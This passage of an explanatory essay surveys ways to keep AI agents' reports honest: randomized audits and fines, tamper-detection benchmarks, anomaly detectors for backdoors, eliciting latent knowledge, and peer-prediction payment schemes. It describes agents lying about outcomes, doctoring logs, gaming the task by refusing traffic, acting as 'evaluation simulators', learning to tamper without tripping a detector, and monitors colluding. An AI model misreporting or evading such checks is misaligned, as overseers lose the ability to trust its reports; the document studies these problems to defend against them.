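A better test would offer the agent a source of reward it had never used. Researchers could train an agent with a score it can't tamper with, stop training, and then let it discover a command that sets the score to the maximum but leaves the task undone. In a second condition, they would disconnect the command from the score and make sure the agent knew this. An agent that seeks reward should use the command only when it works, while an agent that has learned to value the task should do the task in both conditions.

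If an agent ignored the command, the researchers would have to check that it understood the command and wasn't ignoring it only to avoid getting caught. If an agent used the command, they would have to check that it hadn't mistaken it for part of its instructions. Comparing training methods would then show which agents Turner's reply applies to. If agents that plan for reward use the command and policy-gradient agents don't, Turner and Cohen are each right about a different kind of agent. If policy-gradient agents also start using it as they become more capable, Turner's reply is wrong about the agents it was meant to cover.

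## Audits, and events that the evaluator cannot see

The designs discussed so far are meant to remove the agent's reasons to lie or tamper. A company can also leave those reasons in place and check some of the reports.

In the overnight repair, the company pays 1 for a report of "up" and nothing for "down". Suppose an engineer investigates a random fraction a of the "up" reports, using measurements from customers' computers that the agent can't alter. If the engineer finds an outage, the agent loses the payment and pays a fine of L. After an outage, an honest "down" earns 0 and a false "up" earns on average

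(1 − a) − aL = 1 − a(1 + L).

The agent therefore gains nothing by lying if a is at least 1/(1 + L). With a fine of L = 9, auditing one report in ten is enough. The engineer doesn't need to audit reports of "down", because the agent never gains by inventing an outage.

Once the agent gains nothing by lying, careful work is worth 0.7 to it and careless work 0.5. Audits that are too rare to make the agent honest can still make it careful. If a false "up" is worth v on average, an agent that lies after every outage earns 0.7 + 0.2v by working carefully and 0.5 + 0.5v by working carelessly, so careful work is better as long as v is below 2/3. With a fine of 9, auditing slightly more than one report in thirty is enough to get careful work, although the agent still lies about every outage.

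### Costly verification

Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that raises money for a project. Only the firm sees how much the project returns, unless someone pays for an audit. The firm and its investor agree in advance on how much the firm will pay for each possible return and when there will be an audit.

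If the firm can choose between two payments without facing an audit, it always makes the smaller one. A workable contract therefore requires the same payment for every return that nobody audits. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract with fixed audit rules looks like ordinary debt. The firm repays a set amount, and the investor audits only when the firm reports a return too low to cover it. Similarly, a company that never audits its repair agent has to pay it the same for reporting "up" or "down" to keep it honest, and then the agent has no reason to work carefully.

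Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than fixed ones. Suppose a firm owes an investor 60 and its project returns either 100 or 20. After a return of 100, an honest firm keeps 40. If the firm instead reports a return of 20 and hands over 20, it keeps 80 unless the investor audits, in which case it loses everything. A firm that cares only about its average gain has no reason to lie once the investor audits half of all reports of 20, so auditing every one wastes money.

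If a penalty can hurt the firm without limit, the investor can make the audit probability as close to zero as it likes. The probability can't be zero, because then nothing would deter lying. In the overnight repair, a fine of 999 would reduce the audits to one in a thousand.

### Limits on fines

Most principals can't impose such fines. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), a model of tax audits, the principal can take no more than the agent turns out to own. If the repair company can only withhold payment, L is zero and the company has to audit every report of "up". If it can also fine the agent 1, it has to audit half of them.

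The company can remove the incentive to lie without a fine by rewarding only audited reports. Suppose it audits one "up" in ten, gives a reward of 10 if the audit confirms the report, and gives nothing for the other nine. A true "up" is still worth 1 on average, and a false one is worth nothing. Adding a tiny fine gives the agent a strict reason not to lie. Decision markets use the same method when they divide a score by the probability of the chosen action. However, nine out of ten good nights bring no reward, which makes the training signal much noisier.

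Very large, rare fines cause a different problem in training. The calculation assumes that the agent knows how often audits happen and how large the fines are. If one lie in a thousand is fined, an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives might tell hundreds of lies before its first fine, and each unpunished lie strengthens the habit.

### Keeping the promise to audit

If the threat of an audit works, every report is honest and the audits find nothing, so the company would save money by skipping them. Pollrich (2017) describes this problem in *Mediated audits* and adds that random audit policies are hard to enforce because outsiders can hardly tell whether the principal (here, the company) is following them.

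An agent that expects the company to skip its audits will lie. Suppose the fine is 9, an audit costs the company 0.5, and catching a false report is worth 10 to the company. If the company can't commit to a policy, in equilibrium it audits one "up" report in ten, and 5% of "up" reports are false. A careful agent produces that rate by lying after about one outage in five. The company audits as often as it would under a binding promise, but the agent is less honest.

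Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can make the promise credible by handing its tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. This achieves the same welfare as a binding promise, but the government can't achieve that welfare by committing itself directly to those totals.

In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a principal who divides a good among many agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much as possible. The best mechanism aims random audits at particular reports and changes how much agents receive, which makes lying less attractive.

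### When the audit can't expose the lie

Even a reliable threat deters lying only if audits expose false reports often enough. If an audit exposes a false report with probability q, the company needs aq to be at least 1/(1 + L). With a fine of L = 1 and q = 0.4, the agent gains by lying even if the company audits every report (a = 1). If the engineer reads only a log that the agent has successfully doctored, q is zero and no fine is large enough.

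*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking records of AI training runs, shows that a doctored record may contain little evidence of tampering. In one attack, a scientist fabricates the end of a run using genuine statistics from earlier in the same run, with a normal amount of noise. Three detectors that used only the submitted statistics rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these detectors was right at least 98% of the time in two tests with a different attack, which poisoned the training labels.

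The framework therefore adds spot-checks of segments of the run. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor checks ten at random, the probability that the auditor misses every fabricated segment is about (1 − s)¹⁰. That is 11% when a fifth of the run is fabricated and 35% when a tenth is.

Auditors may need to check their own instruments too. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) deals with nuclear inspections, where a state might alter a radiation detector to hide a violation. Inspectors run the detector at many random settings and compare its readings with those of another detector of the same type. This is difficult because wear and small manufacturing differences also change the readings.

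Even with perfect instruments, an auditor cannot detect event manipulation just by checking whether the report is true. If the repair agent keeps the service up by turning away nearly all traffic, its report that the service stayed up is true, and the audit will confirm it. To catch this, the engineer has to investigate what the agent did during the night, and the company has to decide which actions deserve a fine.

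### Audits of forecasts that affect the event

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the problem of forecasts that influence events. As in the earlier linear example, a forecast of r pulls the event's probability towards itself with strength α, from p to αr + (1 − α)p. The forecaster receives a Brier score and faces an expected audit fine of (k/2)(r − p)², so larger misreports cost more. If k is greater than 4α − 2, the forecaster does best to report

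r = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. The table shows the best report when p is 0.6.

| Strength α | No audits | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.657 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.625 |

Heavier fines shrink the error but never remove it. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, however large the fine, a forecaster whose probability for the event is strictly between 0 and 1, and not 0.5, gains by reporting a slightly different number. This is because, as with an agent that has a stake in a decision, the gain from a small enough lie exceeds the loss.

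Chan gets a similar result when extreme forecasts push the probability back towards one half, for example because voters stay at home when their candidate seems certain to win. The errors then go in the opposite direction. A principal who doesn't know how people react to a forecast therefore can't tell whether to adjust it up or down.

Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying entirely on the audits. The report then can't increase the forecaster's pay, so honesty is best as long as the expected fine is lowest at r = p. But the auditor needs some independent knowledge of p to make larger misreports riskier, and Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. Chan also leaves open how to fine an algorithm. Developers can subtract reward during training, but once training is finished there may be no reward left to subtract.

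### Why small exaggerations last

A single outcome can prove a report of "up" false, but it can't refute a forecast of 0.8. Suppose the repair agent forecasts 0.8 every night for 100 nights. If it is honest, the service should stay up on about 80 of them, give or take 4. If the true probability were 0.7, the service would stay up on about 70 nights, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the forecasts were honest. But with a true probability of 0.79, the count would be about 79, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish the agent's record from an honest one.

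The typical error in an average over n nights is 0.4/√n. An exaggeration of size d is twice that error when n is 0.64/d², which is 64 nights for an exaggeration of 0.1 and 6,400 nights for one of 0.01. Until then, the exaggerated forecasts look the same as honest forecasts from an agent that does better work. The number of nights needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, and Lovén and Tarkoma point out that no test based on outcomes can improve on that rate.

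Small exaggerations can therefore earn the agent more than large ones before anyone notices them. Suppose an exaggeration of size d earns 0.1d a night, ignoring any penalty for inaccuracy. The agent collects 0.64 over 64 nights by exaggerating by 0.1, and 6.4 over 6,400 nights by exaggerating by 0.01. The fine needed to cancel the gain is ten times as large for the smaller exaggeration.

### Questions that nobody can check

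Longer monitoring helps only if the auditor eventually learns what happened. Some code has flaws that no reviewer will find. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that shares its laser scans with a human operator. Only the drone can work out from the scans what objects are nearby.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows in such cases, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. A fact is latent if the people asking about it can't observe it directly.

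Fines don't solve this problem, because they work only if the agent might get caught. Friedl and colleagues make a related distinction between mechanism design, which takes an agent's preferences as given and makes honesty serve those preferences in a particular situation, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an agent to stay honest even when its answer brings no reward or punishment.

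Suppose the company trains the repair agent on nights when engineers established exactly what happened, and rewards every correct answer. An honest agent, which reports whether the service stayed up, gets full marks. So does an agent that reports what it predicts the engineers will conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*. The two agents give identical answers throughout training, but after a new kind of outage that the engineers would miss, the honest agent reports "down" and the evaluation simulator reports "up".

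### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that training on feedback can't rule out the evaluation simulator. Their theorem covers training methods that don't favour any one agent over another if both behave optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

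The proof relies on the two agents earning the same reward in every training situation, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. More examples of the same kind don't help. Harder examples can expose some simulators, but the risk remains as long as the evaluator would still be wrong somewhere outside the training data.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome. Training might usually produce honest agents, for instance if reporting the state of a server is easier to learn than modelling the engineers who inspect it. A separate theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.

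The proofs use several simplifying assumptions:

- Each question asks for the value of one variable, such as whether the service is up.
- The developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the agent can't misunderstand the question.
- The agent is right about what it directly observes.
- The evaluator rewards the answer that it considers most probable, using a correct model of the world.

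Most of these assumptions make honesty easier to achieve than it would be in practice. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the agent's reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that reports "down" and then crashes the server.

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out methods that distinguish between agents with the same behaviour. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator reach their answers by different computations, so developers might be able to tell them apart by examining the model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback in training, though their theorem doesn't show that this would work.

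### Detecting tampering from inside the model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides an early test of this approach. Each example contains a text, several measurements and a true outcome. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In the other examples, the measurements sometimes all look good even though the outcome is bad. A detector has to separate these fakes from real successes without being told which is which.

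One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs that may remove a diamond from a vault. The measurements cover the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one faked example, the program takes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description. Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor. Of the other two, one involves edited texts and the other involves functions that pass their tests but are wrong.

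The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. They trained one probe to recognise failed tampering, using cases where some measurements look good and others look bad because someone may have tampered with only part of the record. They hoped that successful tampering would produce similar activations. This probe beat simple baselines on the diamonds, stories and edited texts, but no method did much better than the baselines on the faulty functions.

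This probe needs examples of botched tampering, which a careful agent might never produce. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that does not need them in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and to disagree confidently on some of the others. One classifier can then learn to track the measurements while the other tracks the real outcome. The method came within one percentage point of the earlier probe on the diamonds but did worse on the stories.

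Other researchers look for any unusual internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Researchers train a detector only on easy Alice examples, then test whether it can recognise hard Bob examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 32 different ones. Detection usually became harder, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly relied on recognising the names. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

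*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well trusted data account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It tests this method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to show when a trigger appears. The method worked even on models designed to hide the backdoor from detectors that read their activations.

The table gives the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random normal example against a random bad one. Guessing would score 0.5.

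| Source | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues, probe trained on failed tampering | Fake diamonds; fake profits | 0.95; 0.86 |
| Daniels and colleagues, same type of probe | Fake diamonds; fake profits | 0.985; 0.961 |
| Johnston and colleagues, best average for each model | Faulty rule in Mistral 7B; in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.936; 0.791 |
| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | Backdoors in language models | At least 0.98 |

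Daniels and colleagues suspect that the difference between the first two rows comes from random variation in training. They warn against comparing the numbers directly, so the difference doesn't establish progress. The researchers also produced the fakes in these datasets with templates and prompts, so no agent had learned to avoid the detector. In the REALab experiment, by contrast, an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper without setting it off.

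*Telling FIBS* (2026) studies a setting closer to the overnight repair, because the models it monitors act as agents with tools. It trains probes on statements that contradict text in the model's context, so researchers can label a statement as false without first working out what the model believes. It reports that the probes detect sabotage and also catch deception that the model doesn't put into words.

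A detector doesn't have to be perfect to make audits more effective. Suppose it flags seven in ten false reports and the engineer checks every flagged report. A fine of about 0.43 is then enough to deter lying, whereas the fine would have to be 9 if the engineer checked one report in ten at random. If nobody can check the event, the company has to act on the flag alone. The company can estimate the detector's error rate only from cases where it knows the truth, and has to hope that the detector works equally well on the rest.

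## Peer prediction: paying reporters for how well they predict each other

When nobody can check whether the service stayed up, the company can ask several witnesses and compare their reports. *Peer prediction* rewards each reporter for how well its report predicts the reports of others who observed the same event, so the principal never has to learn the truth. Economists developed it to reward honest product reviews, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

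Suppose the company sets up two monitors, AI agents that take no part in the repair and have no stake in its outcome beyond their pay. The service is up with probability 0.8. Each monitor sees the true state with probability 0.7 and the opposite state otherwise, and their errors are independent. Both see "up" with probability 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.41, and the probabilities of the other combinations are calculated the same way.

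| | Peer sees "up" | Peer sees "down" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees "up" | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Monitor sees "down" | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplest scheme pays each monitor 1 if the two reports agree. When a monitor sees "down", its peer also sees "down" with probability 0.17/0.38 = 0.447. If the peer is honest, the monitor earns 0.447 on average by reporting "down" and 0.553 by reporting "up", so it earns more by lying. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for both monitors to always report "up", which earns each of them 1.

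Paying for agreement suppresses surprising reports, which are the ones the company most needs. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so they would hide the bad experience if the site paid for matching reports.

### Scoring a forecast of the peer's report

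Miller and colleagues solve this by turning each report into a forecast of the peer's report and paying for the forecast's accuracy. The company makes the forecast itself, using the probabilities in the table. If a monitor reports "up", the company forecasts that the peer will report "up" with probability 0.41/0.62 = 0.661. If the monitor reports "down", that probability is 0.21/0.38 = 0.553. The company then pays the monitor a Brier score, 1 − (r − o)², where r is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the peer reports "up" and 0 if it reports "down".

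| Monitor's report | Pay if the peer says "up" | Pay if the peer says "down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 0.885 | 0.563 |
| "Down" | 0.800 | 0.695 |

A monitor that reports "down" earns more when its peer disagrees, because even then the forecast leans towards "up".

Honesty is an equilibrium under any strictly proper scoring rule. After seeing the service, the monitor has some belief about what an honest peer will report. If the monitor is honest, the company's forecast of the peer's report equals that belief, which gives the monitor the highest expected score. A false report produces a different forecast and a strictly lower expected score. The same argument applies to the peer, so neither gains by lying while the other is honest.

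The proof requires that different observations lead to different beliefs about the peer. Miller and colleagues call this *stochastic relevance* and show that it fails only by coincidence. Here, it would fail if the monitors were right exactly half the time.

In the example, a lie lowers the expected payment by (0.661 − 0.553)² = 0.0118. The reward for looking at the service is even smaller, about 0.0045 a night, because a monitor that doesn't look can always say "up" and lose 0.0118 only on the 38% of nights when it would have seen "down". If looking costs 0.01, the monitor won't look. The company can correct this by multiplying all payments by 2.3, and honesty will still be optimal.

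The company's probabilities also have to match the monitors' beliefs. Under the Brier rule, a monitor does best by choosing the forecast closer to its own belief, so it says "up" only if it thinks its peer has more than a 0.607 chance of saying "up". Suppose both monitors know that a risky update has cut the service's chance of staying up to 0.5, but the company still assumes 0.8. A monitor that sees "up" now thinks an honest peer has only a 0.58 chance of saying "up", so it reports "down". Miller and colleagues suggest also asking reporters for private information like this, preferably before they observe the event.

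### Equilibria that reveal nothing

There are other equilibria besides honesty. If the peer always says "up", a monitor earns 0.885 by saying "up" and 0.800 by saying "down", so both always saying "up" is an equilibrium. Each earns more this way than the average of 0.767 for honesty, and neither has to look at the service. Both always saying "down" is another equilibrium, though each monitor earns only 0.695. Economists call such equilibria *uninformative*, because the reports don't depend on what the reporters saw.

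Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for two reporters, one event and two possible reports. If the principal collects only the reports, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

The two monitors show why. Under any payment rule, the expected gain from saying "up" instead of "down" changes linearly with the probability that the peer says "up". For honesty to be strictly best, this gain must be positive when that probability is 0.661 and negative when it is 0.553. The gain must therefore also be positive at 1 and negative at 0, so whichever report the peer gives, a monitor earns more by matching it than by contradicting it.

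Honest monitors disagree on 42% of nights. If a monitor could match its peer on those nights too, its average pay would rise to 0.62 times the payment for two "up" reports plus 0.38 times the payment for two "down" reports. At least one of those two payments must therefore be higher than the average pay for honest reporting.

With three or more monitors, Miller and colleagues' method can balance the budget by charging each monitor an amount equal to another monitor's payment. The monitors then can't all earn more by always saying "up", but doing so still saves them the effort of looking. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) modifies the method so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. The modified version needs many reporters and a principal who knows all the probabilities.

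### What people do when paid this way

Uninformative equilibria might not matter if people were honest anyway, for instance because they couldn't easily coordinate on a lie. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested this in 2014 with about 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Players imagined visiting a house on Halloween. Half of the houses gave out M&M's with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.7; otherwise, they gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round players saw a summary of the others' claims.

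The first two payment rules compared each player with one other player. The last two used the claims of all three other players. Rules that do this can remove the equilibria where everyone makes the same claim, or pay players poorly in those equilibria.

| Payment rule | Expected pay for honesty | Pay if everyone makes the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
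|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Agreeing on either candy pays the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% | None |
| Identical claims pay badly | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules mostly stopped players from settling on fixed claims but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing.

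Another group received a flat 0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with at most 20% in the four-player games. But the players on flat pay played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with. Honesty also took no effort in this experiment, because players saw their candy automatically. A monitor has to look at the service, and flat pay would give it no reason to. The experiment shows that people can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, but it doesn't test whether peer prediction can get people to work for their information.

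Other evidence is more favourable. Shnayder and colleagues cite a study in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem. Participants in that study had many possible reports to choose from, which makes coordination harder. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran online opinion polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets.

### The Bayesian truth serum

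In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method that works even if the principal doesn't know the probabilities. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, an answer then receives the score

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

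This rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. A proper scoring rule rewards the predictions separately.

Suppose the company has hundreds of monitors. If the service is up, 70% of them see "up", and if it is down, 30% do. Monitors that saw "up" predict that 66.1% will say "up", and those that saw "down" predict 55.3%. If all of them are honest, their answers receive these scores:

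| State of the service | Score for "up" | Score for "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Down | −0.66 | 0.53 |

A monitor that sees "down" still assigns probability 0.632 to the service being up and expects most other monitors to report "up". But its expected reward is 0.07 for reporting "down" and −0.17 for reporting "up", because its own observation is evidence that "down" is more common than monitors that saw "up" will predict.

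Prelec proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium if respondents share the same initial beliefs, update them correctly, and are so numerous that no single answer noticeably changes the share giving each answer. Other equilibria also exist. If everyone says "up" and predicts that everyone will, each answer scores ln 1 = 0. Honest answers score 0.047 on average, but if answers and predictions have equal weight, the prediction scores cancel this out and the total is always zero. A 2012 version by Witkowski and Parkes works for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward in that version.

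Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. In the truth-serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants received $25, while in the control groups a random third did. Some participants in each condition also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Truth-serum participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items than control participants and about as many real ones, even when they were paid for each item they claimed.

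The experimenters had told participants in the first experiment that honesty would raise their scores, so they may have been responding to that assurance. But in another experiment, people who received truth-serum payments without an explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Participants in the first experiment had no obvious way to coordinate, because their scores depended on answers from earlier sessions, but the candy game gave players many rounds to learn what their partners would claim.

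### Comparing reports across many nights

Dasgupta and Ghosh make honesty the best-paid equilibrium by using several events. Two monitors that always say "up" agree about Monday, but one monitor's report for Tuesday also agrees with the other's report for Wednesday. If they are honest, they agree more often about the same night than across different nights. The company can therefore pay a monitor

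An agent's reward is 1 if its report for night A agrees with its peer's report for that night, with 1 subtracted if its report for night B agrees with its peer's report for night C.

The monitors don't know which night will play which role.

| What both monitors do | Agreement on the same night | Agreement across nights | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.58 | 0.529 | 0.051 |
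| Always say "up" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.58 | 0.529 | 0.051 |

No combination of strategies pays reporters more than honesty, and the only one that pays the same is for every reporter to swap the labels. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that there are two possible states, that the events are alike and independent, and that reporters who make an effort do no worse than guessing. They also show that if there is any chance that each event has a trusted reporter who is honest and right more than half the time, honesty with full effort is essentially the only equilibrium. The principal doesn't need to know who the trusted reporters are.

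Shnayder and colleagues extend the method to more than two possible reports. Suppose a monitor can also see that the service is "slow", and that seeing "slow" makes it more likely that the peer sees "down". Paying only for exact matches may then reward lies. Their *correlated agreement* mechanism uses the quantity

Δ(i, j) = P(monitor sees i and peer sees j) − P(monitor sees i) × P(peer sees j).

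A pair of reports earns a point if its Δ is positive. As before, the company adds the point if both reports are about the same night and subtracts it if they are about different nights.

However the monitors report, their expected pay is the sum of the Δ(i, j), each multiplied by the probability that their reports earn a point when they see i and j. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when every positive Δ is multiplied by 1 and every negative Δ by 0. Honest reporting achieves this. A monitor that ignores what it sees has an expected pay of 0, because each column of Δ sums to zero.

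Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. No strategy pays more than honesty, and strategies that ignore the evidence pay less, but some dishonest strategies may pay just as much. For instance, if "slow" and "down" have positive Δ with exactly the same reports, a monitor can report both as "down" and lose nothing. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the corresponding condition for strict honesty, which is that no two rows and no two columns of Δ have the same pattern of signs.

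The mechanism needs only two monitors and three nights, but the company has to know which values of Δ are positive. It can estimate this from many nights of reports, but then the guarantee is only approximate.

Both methods assume that the monitors have only the service to base their reports on. If both monitors say "up" on even dates and "down" on odd ones, they always agree about the same night and agree about half the time across nights. That pays 0.5, roughly ten times as much as honest reporting. Shnayder and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Gao and others with pointing out this problem and proposing random checks against the truth as an alternative.

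### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general principle of paying each monitor the mutual information between its reports and its peer's. Mutual information measures how much one set of reports reveals about another. It is zero if either monitor always reports "up", and a monitor can't increase it by distorting what it saw. In the example, honest reports have a mutual information of about 0.006, using natural logarithms.

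The company would have to estimate this number from a limited set of nights. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no estimate of the usual measure from a fixed number of events can be exactly unbiased, because the measure's formula isn't a polynomial in the probabilities.

Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism, introduced in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), replaces the usual measure with one that the company can estimate without bias. For two possible reports, it takes the table of probabilities for each pair of reports and computes the determinant:

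0.41 × 0.17 − 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0256.

Misreporting multiplies this table by a matrix that describes the monitor's strategy, so the table's determinant is multiplied by that matrix's determinant. The matrix's determinant always lies between −1 and 1, so misreporting can't increase the absolute value of the table's determinant. A monitor that flips one report in ten multiplies the table's determinant by 0.8, and one that always reports "up" multiplies it by 0.

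To calculate the payment, the company splits the nights into two halves, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each half, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. With C possible reports, the mechanism needs at least 2C events, so four nights are enough for "up" and "down". The company doesn't need to know any of the probabilities.

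The mechanism is *dominantly truthful*. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines this to mean that honesty maximises a reporter's expected pay whatever strategies the others use, and is strictly better than uninformative reporting if the others are honest. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, where honesty is sure to be best only if the others are honest too. But it assumes that each reporter uses the same strategy for every event, so it doesn't cover a peer whose reports depend on an event's date.

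A payment based on four nights is also very noisy. It is −1, 0 or 1, and for honest monitors it averages 0.0026, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The company would need about 7,500 such payments before the typical error in their average was as small as the average itself. Basing each payment on more nights reduces the relative noise, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly the variance falls as the number of events grows.

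### Estimating how often the peers are wrong

The mechanisms based on mutual information reward a monitor for agreeing with its peer in an informative way, not for being accurate. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how to give a forecaster the same expected score as if somebody had checked the event, by treating a peer's report as a noisy version of the truth and correcting for the noise.

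Let q be the monitor's forecast that the service is up, and S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) the proper scores it would receive if the service were known to be up or down. Let e₁ be the probability that the peer is wrong when the service is up, and e₀ the probability that it is wrong when the service is down. The company pays

- [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "up"
- [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "down".

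In the example, both error rates are 0.3, so the monitor is paid 1.75S(q, 1) − 0.75S(q, 0) if its peer reports that the service is up and 1.75S(q, 0) − 0.75S(q, 1) if the peer reports that it is down. When the service is up, the peer reports this with probability 0.7, and the average payment is S(q, 1). When the service is down, the average is S(q, 0) by the same calculation. Honest forecasting is therefore optimal for the same reason as under an ordinary proper rule, but the payments vary more. A monitor that forecasts 0.632 receives 1.06 or 0.40, whereas a score based on the truth would be 0.86 or 0.60.

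The company can estimate the error rates from how often three other monitors agree. Over many nights, each monitor reports "up" 62% of the time, any two both report "up" 41% of the time, and all three do so 27.98% of the time. Only one pair of rates fits these numbers, with each monitor reporting "up" 70% of the time in one state of the service and 30% in the other.

The company can't tell from the numbers alone which state is which, because a service that is up 80% of the time with honest monitors produces the same reports as one that is up 20% of the time with monitors that report the opposite of what they see. The company therefore also has to know whether the service is up more than half the time.

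With enough monitors and nights, honest reporting is a monitor's best strategy whatever its peers do, provided the peers' reports still carry some information about the service. Liu and colleagues tested their scoring method on 14 sets of real human forecasts and found that its scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy better than those of other peer-prediction methods.

The proof also requires the monitors to make their errors independently. Suppose they all read the same faulty probe. They then agree every night, so the three percentages are equal, and the calculation gives an error rate of zero. The company would pay the monitors as if the probe were always right.

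## Peer prediction when reporters have a stake or can collude

The two monitors in the peer-prediction example are rewarded only through peer payments. Suppose each also gains 1 whenever it reports "up", perhaps because the firm that sells the repair agent also trains the monitors and rewards them for good news. Peer payments can outweigh this gain only if they are large, but large payments give the monitors a stronger reason to collude.

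### The price of a stake

Under Miller and colleagues' rule, a monitor that sees "down" loses about 0.0118 on average by reporting "up". To offset a stake of 1, the company has to multiply every payment by 1/0.0118, or about 85. An honest monitor then collects about 65 a night. The company can reduce this average without changing the incentives by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, but only to about 17 if no payment can fall below zero.

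If the company knows that each monitor gains exactly 1 by saying "up", it can pay 1 extra for "down" and keep the peer scores small. This again uses Boutilier's deduction, and it fails if the company misjudges the size of the stake. A different peer score can also reduce how much the company has to pay. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which compares reports across nights, a false "up" costs a monitor about 0.135, so multiplying the payments by 7.4 is enough to offset the gain of 1.

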